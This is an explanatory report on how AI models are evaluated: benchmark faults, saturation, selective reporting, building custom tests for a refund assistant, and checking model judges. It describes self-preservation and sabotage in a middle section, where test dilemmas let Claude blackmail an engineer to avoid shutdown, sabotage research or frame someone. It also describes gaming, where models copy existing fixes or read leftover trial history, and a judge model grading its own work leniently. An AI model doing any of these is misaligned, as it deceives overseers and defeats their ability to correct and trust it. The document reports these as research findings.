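The scores suggest that faults in the tasks raised results as well as lowering them. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, at least 105 were. Some of these passes may have come from low-coverage tests or lucky guesses. Others may have come from copying, as in Cursor's audit, where a model retrieved existing fixes instead of writing its own.

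OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that its coding agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on that benchmark in an index compiled by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a different benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's agent then rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for its own reasons, and other people can check the faults OpenAI describes by reading the tasks. The change in the index also shows how much one bad benchmark can affect a ranking that averages several.

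Both audits trace most of the faults to the use of reports, fixes and tests that programmers wrote while working together, not as exam questions. Those programmers could ask each other questions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. This would cost more than collecting tasks automatically, and the makers would have to avoid writing only tasks that are easy to specify.

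### Training towards the test

A benchmark score can stop being informative even if the test's items are sound and secret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects this to Goodhart's law, an idea from economic policy that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Developers choose training data and methods partly by how much they raise test scores. Some of those choices improve the ability being tested, while others only improve performance on tasks that look like the test.

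Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. It describes work to stop Claude from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to do something wrong to reach a goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three.

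The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much such data, it fell to about 1%.

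Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations, even though this score alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

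Kutasov and colleagues got a better result from training data that looked less like the test. The data consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model, which faces no temptation itself, gives a careful answer. The model trained on these conversations matched the best result on the original dilemmas with about 1/28 as much data, and it did best overall on the wider audit.

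The two methods produced nearly the same score on the original test but different behaviour elsewhere, so that test could not have shown which was better. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training directly on test-like cases can be worse than useless, because it hides the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. They make an exception for narrow faults that the test cases cover completely, such as one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

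This evidence is limited because the experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic designed the training, the test and the audits. The audits are also tests, so they could become unreliable in the same way if a developer used them for long enough to choose its training methods. Even so, the result suggests that secrecy doesn't fully protect a benchmark, since the model had seen only new items with a similar structure, not the test's own. Keeping the items private prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks, perhaps without knowing that a private benchmark resembles them. Burnham gives this as one reason it is hard to tell whether progress on a hidden test reflects general ability.

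### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅. They divide the gap by its standard error and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*′]

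saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n*′ is the square root of the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use it instead of the number itself so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. An index near 1 means the top five models have scores so close that chance could explain the differences.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but the figure depends heavily on the choice of *n*′. If a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.89 (high) when *n*′ is the square root of the number of items and 0.03 (low) when *n*′ is the full 1,000. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full item count for the whole set, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order remained much the same. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks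 rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

Ulurmak and Kurban also looked for features that keep a benchmark useful for longer. Hiding the test items seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected held up better. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this trend was not statistically significant.

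If a benchmark's items are sound, scores near 100% show that models can do those tasks, which a buyer may want to know. For this reason, Burnham considers even a benchmark that models solve on the day of its release useful. But once a benchmark is saturated, its ranking of models no longer carries over. Two models that score 95% may be far apart on harder work, and a one-point lead may come from faulty items, memorized answers or luck. Claude Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, where both were near or above the estimated ceiling, and by 24 points on SWE-bench Pro.

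New benchmarks don't stay hard for long either. Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be very difficult. A model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. Yet models could do many of the early tasks before Epoch AI released the benchmark.

### How developers choose which scores to report

As old benchmarks become saturated, developers turn to others. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) finds that benchmarks known to be saturated appear less often in developers' recent reports. This is sensible, but it gives developers a wide choice of replacements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks recorded, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one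 model. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

A developer's choice of which benchmarks to report can make a model look better than it is, even when every score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each model will lead on about ten, so each developer can publish a table in which its own model wins every row. The two tables will have few, if any, benchmarks in common, and a buyer who reads only one will expect that model to perform better at work than its equally good competitor.

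Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench presents itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Tests of supposedly general knowledge often cover few subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology.

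Evidence of errors does little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the stored answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress. Their data shows that developers' choices are scattered, but not why developers made them. Some had good reasons to pick new tests, since many of the new benchmarks in 2025 measured work by agents, which older ones did not cover. The study also left out the longer technical documents in which developers often publish more scores. Still, a buyer who relies on announcements sees only the scores that the seller chose to include.

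### What a custom evaluation changes

The most direct way for a team to remove the mismatch in task mix is to write its own evaluation. The bank can draw its items from questions customers have asked, in the same proportions, so it hardly needs to generalise from one kind of task to another. The match lasts only as long as the work stays the same. If the bank starts to offer mortgages, or customers learn to ask the model harder questions, the old items will have the wrong mix, just as a public benchmark would.

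The bank also avoids selective reporting by developers, because it tests every candidate on the same items. Saturation is easier to fix, because the bank can add harder items when all the models pass. Contamination is less likely if the items come from private records. But a software company that builds its test from an open-source project's history would have the same contamination problem as SWE-bench, and any team can leak its own test by publishing it.

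Writing a test privately does not fix a vague definition of what it measures. If the bank's staff have not agreed on what counts as a good answer to a customer in debt, their score will be as hard to interpret as a public benchmark score for "helpfulness". Convenience sampling is, if anything, more tempting for a busy team. The easiest questions to collect may be those sent by email, which leaves out customers who telephone.

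A product team rarely trains a model, but it does something like training towards the test on a smaller scale when it rewrites its instructions to the model, runs the evaluation again and keeps whichever version scores best. After 30 rounds on the same 50 questions, the instructions may suit those questions and few others. Kutasov and colleagues could detect this kind of failure only because they had separate audits to compare with.

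Faulty graders are the most serious risk that a custom evaluation shares with public benchmarks. Three reviewers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, more than most teams can afford, yet at least 82 faults remained. OpenAI found them about a year and a half later, when it audited its own benchmark. Unless the bank audits its own test, nobody will notice that it requires two spaces where the instructions specify one.

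## How does a team build its own evaluation?

The two main guides to building evaluations come from companies that sell language models. Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, covers testing agents, and OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) is for managers. Both draw on the companies' experience with their own products and customers, and neither compares teams that built evaluations with similar teams that did not. Their advice is sensible engineering practice, but nobody has shown how much each step contributes.

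Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers refund requests. It can look up orders, check a customer's identity, issue a refund or pass the case to a member of staff. The shop's policy allows refunds on unused goods for 30 days after delivery and on faulty goods for a year. Staff must approve any refund above £100.

### Reading outputs and defining success

OpenAI suggests reading 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system, sorting the failures into types and counting each type. Suppose the shop's team reads 80 conversations and finds 20 failures. In eight, the assistant refused to refund faulty goods because it applied the 30-day rule. In six, it promised a refund but never issued one. In four, it agreed to a late refund because the customer insisted, and in two it paid out more than £100 without approval.

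The most common failure isn't always the most important, since two large unapproved payments may cost the shop more than eight wrong refusals. For this reason, OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a worked example about checking expense receipts, relates its scores to the money at stake.

The team should also note where each failure began. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Some had plenty of evaluation results but couldn't act on them because they couldn't tell whether the problem was in the instructions, the document search or the model. For the shop's eight wrong refusals, the logs would show which part of the policy the assistant was given. If the search returned only the 30-day rule, rewriting the instructions would not help.

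A team reads its data before choosing a metric. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, complain that evaluation tools push teams towards generic metrics before they have looked at their data. Husain and Shankar sell a course on evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the shop's case supports their point. A generic "helpfulness" score might reward the assistant for the four late refunds, because the customers presumably found them helpful.

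The team can then write down what success means. OpenAI recommends that a small group, including both technical staff and people who know the work, define success and what to avoid at every decision the system makes. For the shop, "handles refunds well" might become three requirements: the right amount reaches the right customer, nobody gets a refund that the policy excludes, and the reply gives the real reason for the decision. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees developed such criteria by listing what they liked and disliked in outputs and working out why.

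### Items and reference solutions

According to Anthropic, 20 to 50 simple items based on real failures make a good start, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. The shop's team can find them in its support queue, its bug reports and the checks it already does by hand before each release. OpenAI also suggests adding rare cases where a mistake would be serious, which the team can invent if it has to.

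Some items must be cases where the assistant should not act. If every customer in the test deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds everyone will score 100%. Anthropic met this problem when it tested web search in Claude. It needed questions that call for a search, such as one about the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The shop's items might include these:

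| Request | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Unused £40 kettle, delivered 12 days ago | Refund £40 |
| Unused £70 jacket, delivered 45 days ago | No refund; explain the 30-day limit |
| £60 toaster that broke after four months | Refund £60 |
| £450 laptop that broke after two months | Pass to staff; issue no refund |
| Question about how long customers have to return a gift | Answer it; issue no refund |
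| Refund on an order that belongs to someone else | No refund; reveal nothing about the order |

Two experts who judge an output separately should reach the same verdict. If two of the shop's staff disagree about whether a toaster with a dented case counts as faulty, the policy is unclear, and the team must clarify it before testing the assistant. Anthropic considers this a benefit of writing tests early.

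Each item also needs a reference solution, a known output that should pass every grader. For the kettle, this would be a suitable reply and a £40 refund in the shop's records. The team runs the graders on the reference solution before it tests the assistant. If the solution fails, the item or a grader is faulty. If a strong model fails an item 100 times out of 100, Anthropic would suspect the item before the model.

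### Graders and isolated trials

Anthropic recommends using code to grade whatever code can check, a model judge where the task needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, for extra checks. In the shop's test, code can compare the refund in the database with the correct amount. A model judge can check whether the reply explains the decision and agrees with the policy. The team has to compare the judge's grades with grades from its own staff before relying on the judge.

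A judge needs precise instructions. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing how well coding agents use a company's technology, advises writing separate conditions for passing, failing and skipping each check. "The reply is clear about payment" leaves the judge to decide what counts as clear. The shop could tell the judge to pass a reply that states the refund amount and when it will arrive, fail one that leaves out either, and skip the check when no refund is due. Without the option to skip, the judge would have to pass or fail a reply over a refund that doesn't exist.

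Microsoft's engineers also stopped asking the judge to calculate total scores, because it had returned plausible but wrong figures that left them with a week of bad data. The judge now decides only the individual checks, and ordinary code calculates the totals.

Anthropic warns against requiring an agent to follow an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. The shop's test should let the assistant read either the policy or the order first, but it should require the assistant to check the customer's identity before paying, because the policy's protection against fraud depends on that check coming first.

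Anthropic also favours partial credit, since an assistant that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but with a weighted total, an assistant that paid the wrong person could make up the lost points by being polite. The shop could record partial credit but still count any wrong payment as a failed trial.

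Every trial should start from the same clean state. Suppose the assistant correctly refunds the kettle in one trial, and the next trial uses the same database. The assistant would see that the customer already has the money and rightly refuse to pay again, but the grader would mark it wrong. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history from earlier trials.

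The test system should otherwise match the live one, with the same model, instructions and tools. Microsoft adds that names can influence an agent. A folder called "test-workspace" or "poc-api" ("poc" is short for "proof of concept") suggests that the work is only a trial, so a neutral name is safer.

### Reading transcripts and holding items back

A score does not show why a trial failed, so someone has to read transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned, but the grader counted it as a failure. If the shop's assistant did something similar, the team could read the transcript and decide whether to change the grader or close the loophole. Transcripts of passing trials are worth reading too,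 since an assistant may correctly refuse a refund on the jacket only because it failed to find the order.

The team can check whether new instructions work beyond the test items by dividing those items before it starts rewriting the instructions. With 60 items, it might use 40 for daily work and set aside the other 20 to run only before a release. If the assistant passes 95% of the working items but 70% of the reserved ones, much of the improvement probably won't reach customers. Near-copies of the same complaint must go into the same group, or the reserved items will repeat cases the team has already worked on. Each time the team changes the instructions because of a reserved item, that item becomes a working one and needs a replacement.

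### New abilities and old ones

A team needs different items for capability tests, which measure a new ability, and regression tests, which check that the system still does what it used to do. The pass rate on capability tests should start low, so that there is room to improve, while the pass rate on regression tests should stay close to 100%. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to handle orders in which only some of the goods are faulty. The first version might pass 20% of the items that test this. Once the assistant passes nearly all of them reliably, the team moves them to the regression set and runs them after every change. Descript, the video-editing company, keeps a separate set for each purpose.

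Teams tend to build regression sets from incidents. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu describes how this works on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a faulty change gets past the team's automated code reviewer and causes an incident, the team adds that change to the reviewer's test set. It also turns common complaints into tests, such as Claude Code stopping after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue. Wu acknowledges that the tests do not cover everything. The team runs the whole set on each new model before switching to it. Anthropic says that companies with such tests can adopt a new model in days rather than the weeks it takes companies without them.

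The test has to change along with the system. OpenAI advises sampling live conversations on a schedule, sending the unclear or costly ones to experts, and adding their verdicts to the test. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the correct outcome for the jacket changes from a refusal to a refund. Microsoft treats a test with any change to its grading rules as a new measuring instrument, so the shop would have to rerun the old assistant on the revised test before comparing it with a new one.

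OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down on 30 November. A team that keeps its items, reference solutions and grading rules in ordinary files can move them to another tool if a hosted service closes. Anthropic's guide lists several commercial evaluation products in an appendix, but notes that many teams begin with simple scripts and that a tool is only as good as the items a team runs through it.

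### One success or every success

Because an agent's behaviour varies, a team has to decide what several trials of the same item should add up to. Two measures are common. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

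For an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Trials (*k*) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 6% |

Pass@k suits tasks where one good attempt is enough and somebody can recognise it. A programmer can ask for three versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. The shop can't send a customer three different decisions, so it needs pass^k. If three customers make the same request, pass^3 is the chance that all three get the right answer.

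A team should calculate both measures for each item and then average them, because assistants with the same overall success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose one assistant has a 75% chance of passing each of 40 items, while another always passes 30 of them and always fails the other 10. Both pass 75% of trials, but the first has a pass^3 of 42% and the second 75%. They also need different fixes, since the first is inconsistent on every item and the second probably lacks a rule or a tool that the 10 failed items need.

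### Items that a model writes

Some tools generate a test from a team's own documents. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source tool that splits the documents into passages and has several language models write questions and answers, quoting the text that supports each answer. The tool then discards questions whose quotations do not closely match the source and removes near-duplicates.

Twenty trained annotators checked 2,000 of the questions against the documents, with three ratings for each question. They judged about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. At that rate, about 30 questions in a set of 200 would be faulty. The share of valid questions varied widely between the models that generated them, and the best model reached 96%. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

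*YourBench* also describes an attempt to recreate seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, at a total cost of under $15. The models' average scores across all seven subjects ranked them in the same order as the original test did. For individual subjects, however, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.38. The single-subject result is more relevant to a shop testing models on one refund policy.

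Even a set of valid questions would leave gaps. A model that reads only the refund policy will tend to write questions about what the policy says, such as how long a customer has to return a kettle. It is less likely to write a case in which a customer gives the wrong order number, or an assistant promises a refund and never pays it. The models that write the questions can also pass on their own biases, and anyone can keep generating sets until one favours the model they prefer. *BenchBench* (2026), a test of how well models write benchmarks, attaches quality flags to individual items so that researchers can select a core set. Generated questions are useful as drafts for staff to correct and use alongside items from real conversations.

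### A research question with no public test

A research team may have no users, support queue or past failures to draw on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure how well AI models choose experiments, an ability it calls experimental research taste. The definition covers designing experiments on a fixed problem and drawing conclusions from the results, but not deciding which problems are worth solving.

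Other researchers have tested "research taste" in quite different ways. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and scored the models by their agreement with experienced researchers. *TastyBench* instead asked models to predict how quickly papers would gain citations, a substitute that the paper itself says may be flawed. The definition affects the result. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs in *TASTE*, below the estimated human level of 77%, while the best model in *TasteVal* beat the experts.

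Jaffe and Sherburn had no real requests to sample, so they wrote criteria for their tasks before building them. Each task had to be realistic, have no solution online, and be scored on a continuous scale that left room for scores far above an expert's. An expert also had to be able to make real progress on it with limited computing. Together, the tasks had to cover a range of topics in AI research. They built eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each took about 30 hours to design and build.

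Every task went through three reviews. The researchers compared the written plan with the criteria, then read transcripts of trial runs by agents. Finally, a person tried to cheat the scoring and then to solve the task. Tasks that failed a review went back for revision or were dropped.

The hardest part of the design was separating skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. The model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is the same in every test, so a Researcher that programs well but plans badly gains little. Monitoring models check both the Researcher's instructions and the Coder's reports to enforce this division.

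Jaffe and Sherburn used human experts' work as the baseline instead of a reference solution. They recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task with the same Coder and the same limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip, and took the best attempt. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 40 / 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

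The Researcher sees its score on one set of data while it works, but its final result comes from a hidden set. The hidden set serves the same purpose as the shop's locked items. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks themselves secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check the tasks for faults the way OpenAI's engineers checked SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers also built variants of the test to check other explanations for their results. To find out whether dividing the work held models back, they let Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided. They then hid the scoring method and the running score in four tasks, because real research rarely provides such clear feedback. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant,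 but it suggests that the main result depends partly on having a score to aim for. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks are also smaller and easier to check than work at leading AI companies.

### Doing without a formal evaluation

Many teams release products without a set of test items. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the developers of 20 agent systems in live or pilot use. Fifteen of the teams had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. In a separate survey, only 31 developers answered a question about evaluation methods, and 74% of them said that people checked the outputs.

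Some of these teams had practical reasons for not building tests. In regulated fields, there was little public data, and collecting and labelling examples took months. One supplier customised its agent so heavily for each client that a shared test made little sense. Mistakes by an AI agent used in insurance came to light only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Tests were hard to build in these cases, but that doesn't mean the teams didn't need them. The study includes only systems that reached users, so it cannot show how many projects failed for lack of testing.

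A better argument for informal methods is that real use reveals problems nobody thought to test for. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's staff first and releases only those that enough people keep using. Twelve of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with "vibe checks", informal trials judged by feel. One, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters and scored each result out of ten in a spreadsheet. A formal test would hardly have improved on that person's judgement of whether a line sounded like the character. Van der Maden and colleagues regard such checks as a necessary response to unpredictable systems. Anthropic also grants that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition while building a prototype.

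Informal methods are enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and reverse, and when changes have effects large enough to see without counting. They are also safer if a person approves each output before it takes effect. After a few days of informal trials, the shop could release an assistant that only drafts replies, because staff would still decide every refund. Their corrections would later supply items for a test.

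If the assistant issues refunds itself, user feedback becomes one-sided. Customers who are wrongly refused will complain, but those who get money they are not owed will probably keep quiet. An A/B test that measures customer satisfaction could even favour the version that grants a refund whenever a customer insists.

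## How does a team check that its grader is right?

Code can check the amount of a refund but not whether a reply explains a refusal clearly, because there are many good ways to explain one. Most professional work is like this, and experts are slow to grade it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that each expert comparison on OpenAI's GDPval took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks, three outputs per task and three graders per output, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, a year's work for one person.

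A team that reruns its test after every change can't wait that long, so it usually gives such questions to a model judge. It then needs to know how often the judge is wrong and whether it tends to score too high or too low.

### What each kind of grader misses

A code check applies the same rule every time, but it rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader marked 96.12 as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model had a less restrictive scaffold. Faulty tests in SWE-bench also rejected working code. A code check also misses faults it doesn't test for, such as a rude reply that comes with the right refund.

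Human graders would notice a rude reply, but they get tired, differ in strictness and are bad at mechanical checks such as counting words. A model judge can handle any wording and grade thousands of replies overnight. However, it may pass a confident reply that misstates policy, and it will probably repeat that mistake throughout the test.

### Comparing the judge with experts

To validate a judge, a team has experts label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then runs the judge on the same sample. Suppose the shop's staff label 100 replies:

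| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff call it good | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Staff call it bad | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The judge passes 72 of the 80 good replies, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It fails 12 of the 20 bad ones, so its specificity is 0.60. The judge and the staff agree on 84 of the 100 replies, but a judge that passed everything would agree with the staff on 80. When most outputs are good, raw agreement is a poor measure of whether the judge can recognise a bad one.

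Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The staff and the judge each pass 80% of replies. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, while the judge that passes everything gets 0.

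A team that chooses a judge by kappa can still choose the wrong one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Raw agreement is higher for B, at 90% compared with 85% for A, although a judge that never flagged anything would have reached 92%. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is also higher for B, at about 0.42 compared with 0.38.

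Collot and colleagues recommend averaging sensitivity and specificity instead, which favours A. They do so because sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, is the share of a true difference between two models that remains in the judge's scores. A difference of ten points shrinks to about six with judge A and five with judge B. This shrinkage matters most to a team comparing models. A team that has to investigate every flagged response might still prefer B, which raised 69 false alarms to A's 133.

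Published agreement figures also need careful reading. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on sets of outputs that people had already labelled. On MT-Bench, which compares pairs of chatbot replies, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If chance agreement were one-third, as they assume, 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. The 85% also excludes every pair that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

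A judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The shop therefore can't rely on someone else's validation.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that medical researchers devised in 1978 for screening tests:

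true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop changes its assistant and the judge passes 70% of 1,000 new replies. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, the estimated share of good replies is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. To check this, suppose 600 replies are good and 400 are bad. The judge passes 540 of the good replies and 160 of the bad, which makes 700.

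The raw score was exactly right for the old assistant because the judge wrongly passed eight replies and wrongly failed eight. With these error rates, the mistakes cancel only when 80% of replies are good. The score is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are. A judge can therefore look accurate on the labelled sample and still be off by ten points on the assistant's next version.

The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by 0.50. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 60% has a standard error of about ten points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 20 bad replies. Labelling 80 more bad replies would reduce the standard error to about six points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample and using it to decide whether to label more good outputs or more bad ones.

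### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The formula works for a new version with a different pass rate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but they may change. Suppose a second version of the shop's assistant also gets 60% of replies right, but its bad replies sound more convincing, so the judge catches only 40% of them. The judge then passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of its replies. If the team applies the old error rates, the corrected figure is (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 76%. The second version then appears 16 points better than the first, although both get 60% of replies right.

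*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

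Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method starts from the human pass rate on each model's labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust it. This got the direction of the difference right but put Gemma about 15 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. Even a team comparing two versions of its own instructions should therefore label outputs from both.

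### Own answers, order and length

Some models are too lenient when they grade their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade outputs from all 12, including programs that could be checked with code. GPT-5 judged 97% of the program tests correctly. But when a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had. Part of the reason could be that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but when outputs were sorted into four groups by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of them.

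On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 graded itself about four points out of 100 higher than its general strictness would predict. The reference scores came from a panel of other models, not physicians. The Llama judges showed no self-preference on HealthBench. In another test, a majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it. The shop should at least avoid a judge from the same family as its assistant, and check whether Inspect is set to have a model grade itself.

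When a judge compares two answers, the order of the answers may affect its verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, then the same pairs with one irrelevant change, such as swapping their order. They also repeated the unchanged pairs to measure how often verdicts flip by chance, and subtracted that rate. Beyond chance, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 in 100 for two judges from 2024.

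Order still matters on other tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. This study used different judges, and two summaries of one text may be close in quality, which makes a verdict easier to reverse. *BayesJudge* (2026), which also tested summaries, found a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

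A team can detect this bias by having the grader judge each pair in both orders, and can treat the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. Repeating the test in the same order won't reveal the bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, yet it chose one position in about 69% of comparisons.

Findings on whether judges favour longer answers conflict more. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama judges preferred expanded answers while Claude preferred shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the 2026 judges they tested penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. Some of this disagreement may be due to the kind of text added. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), judges penalised obvious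 filler, but some rewarded empty clauses that sounded authoritative.

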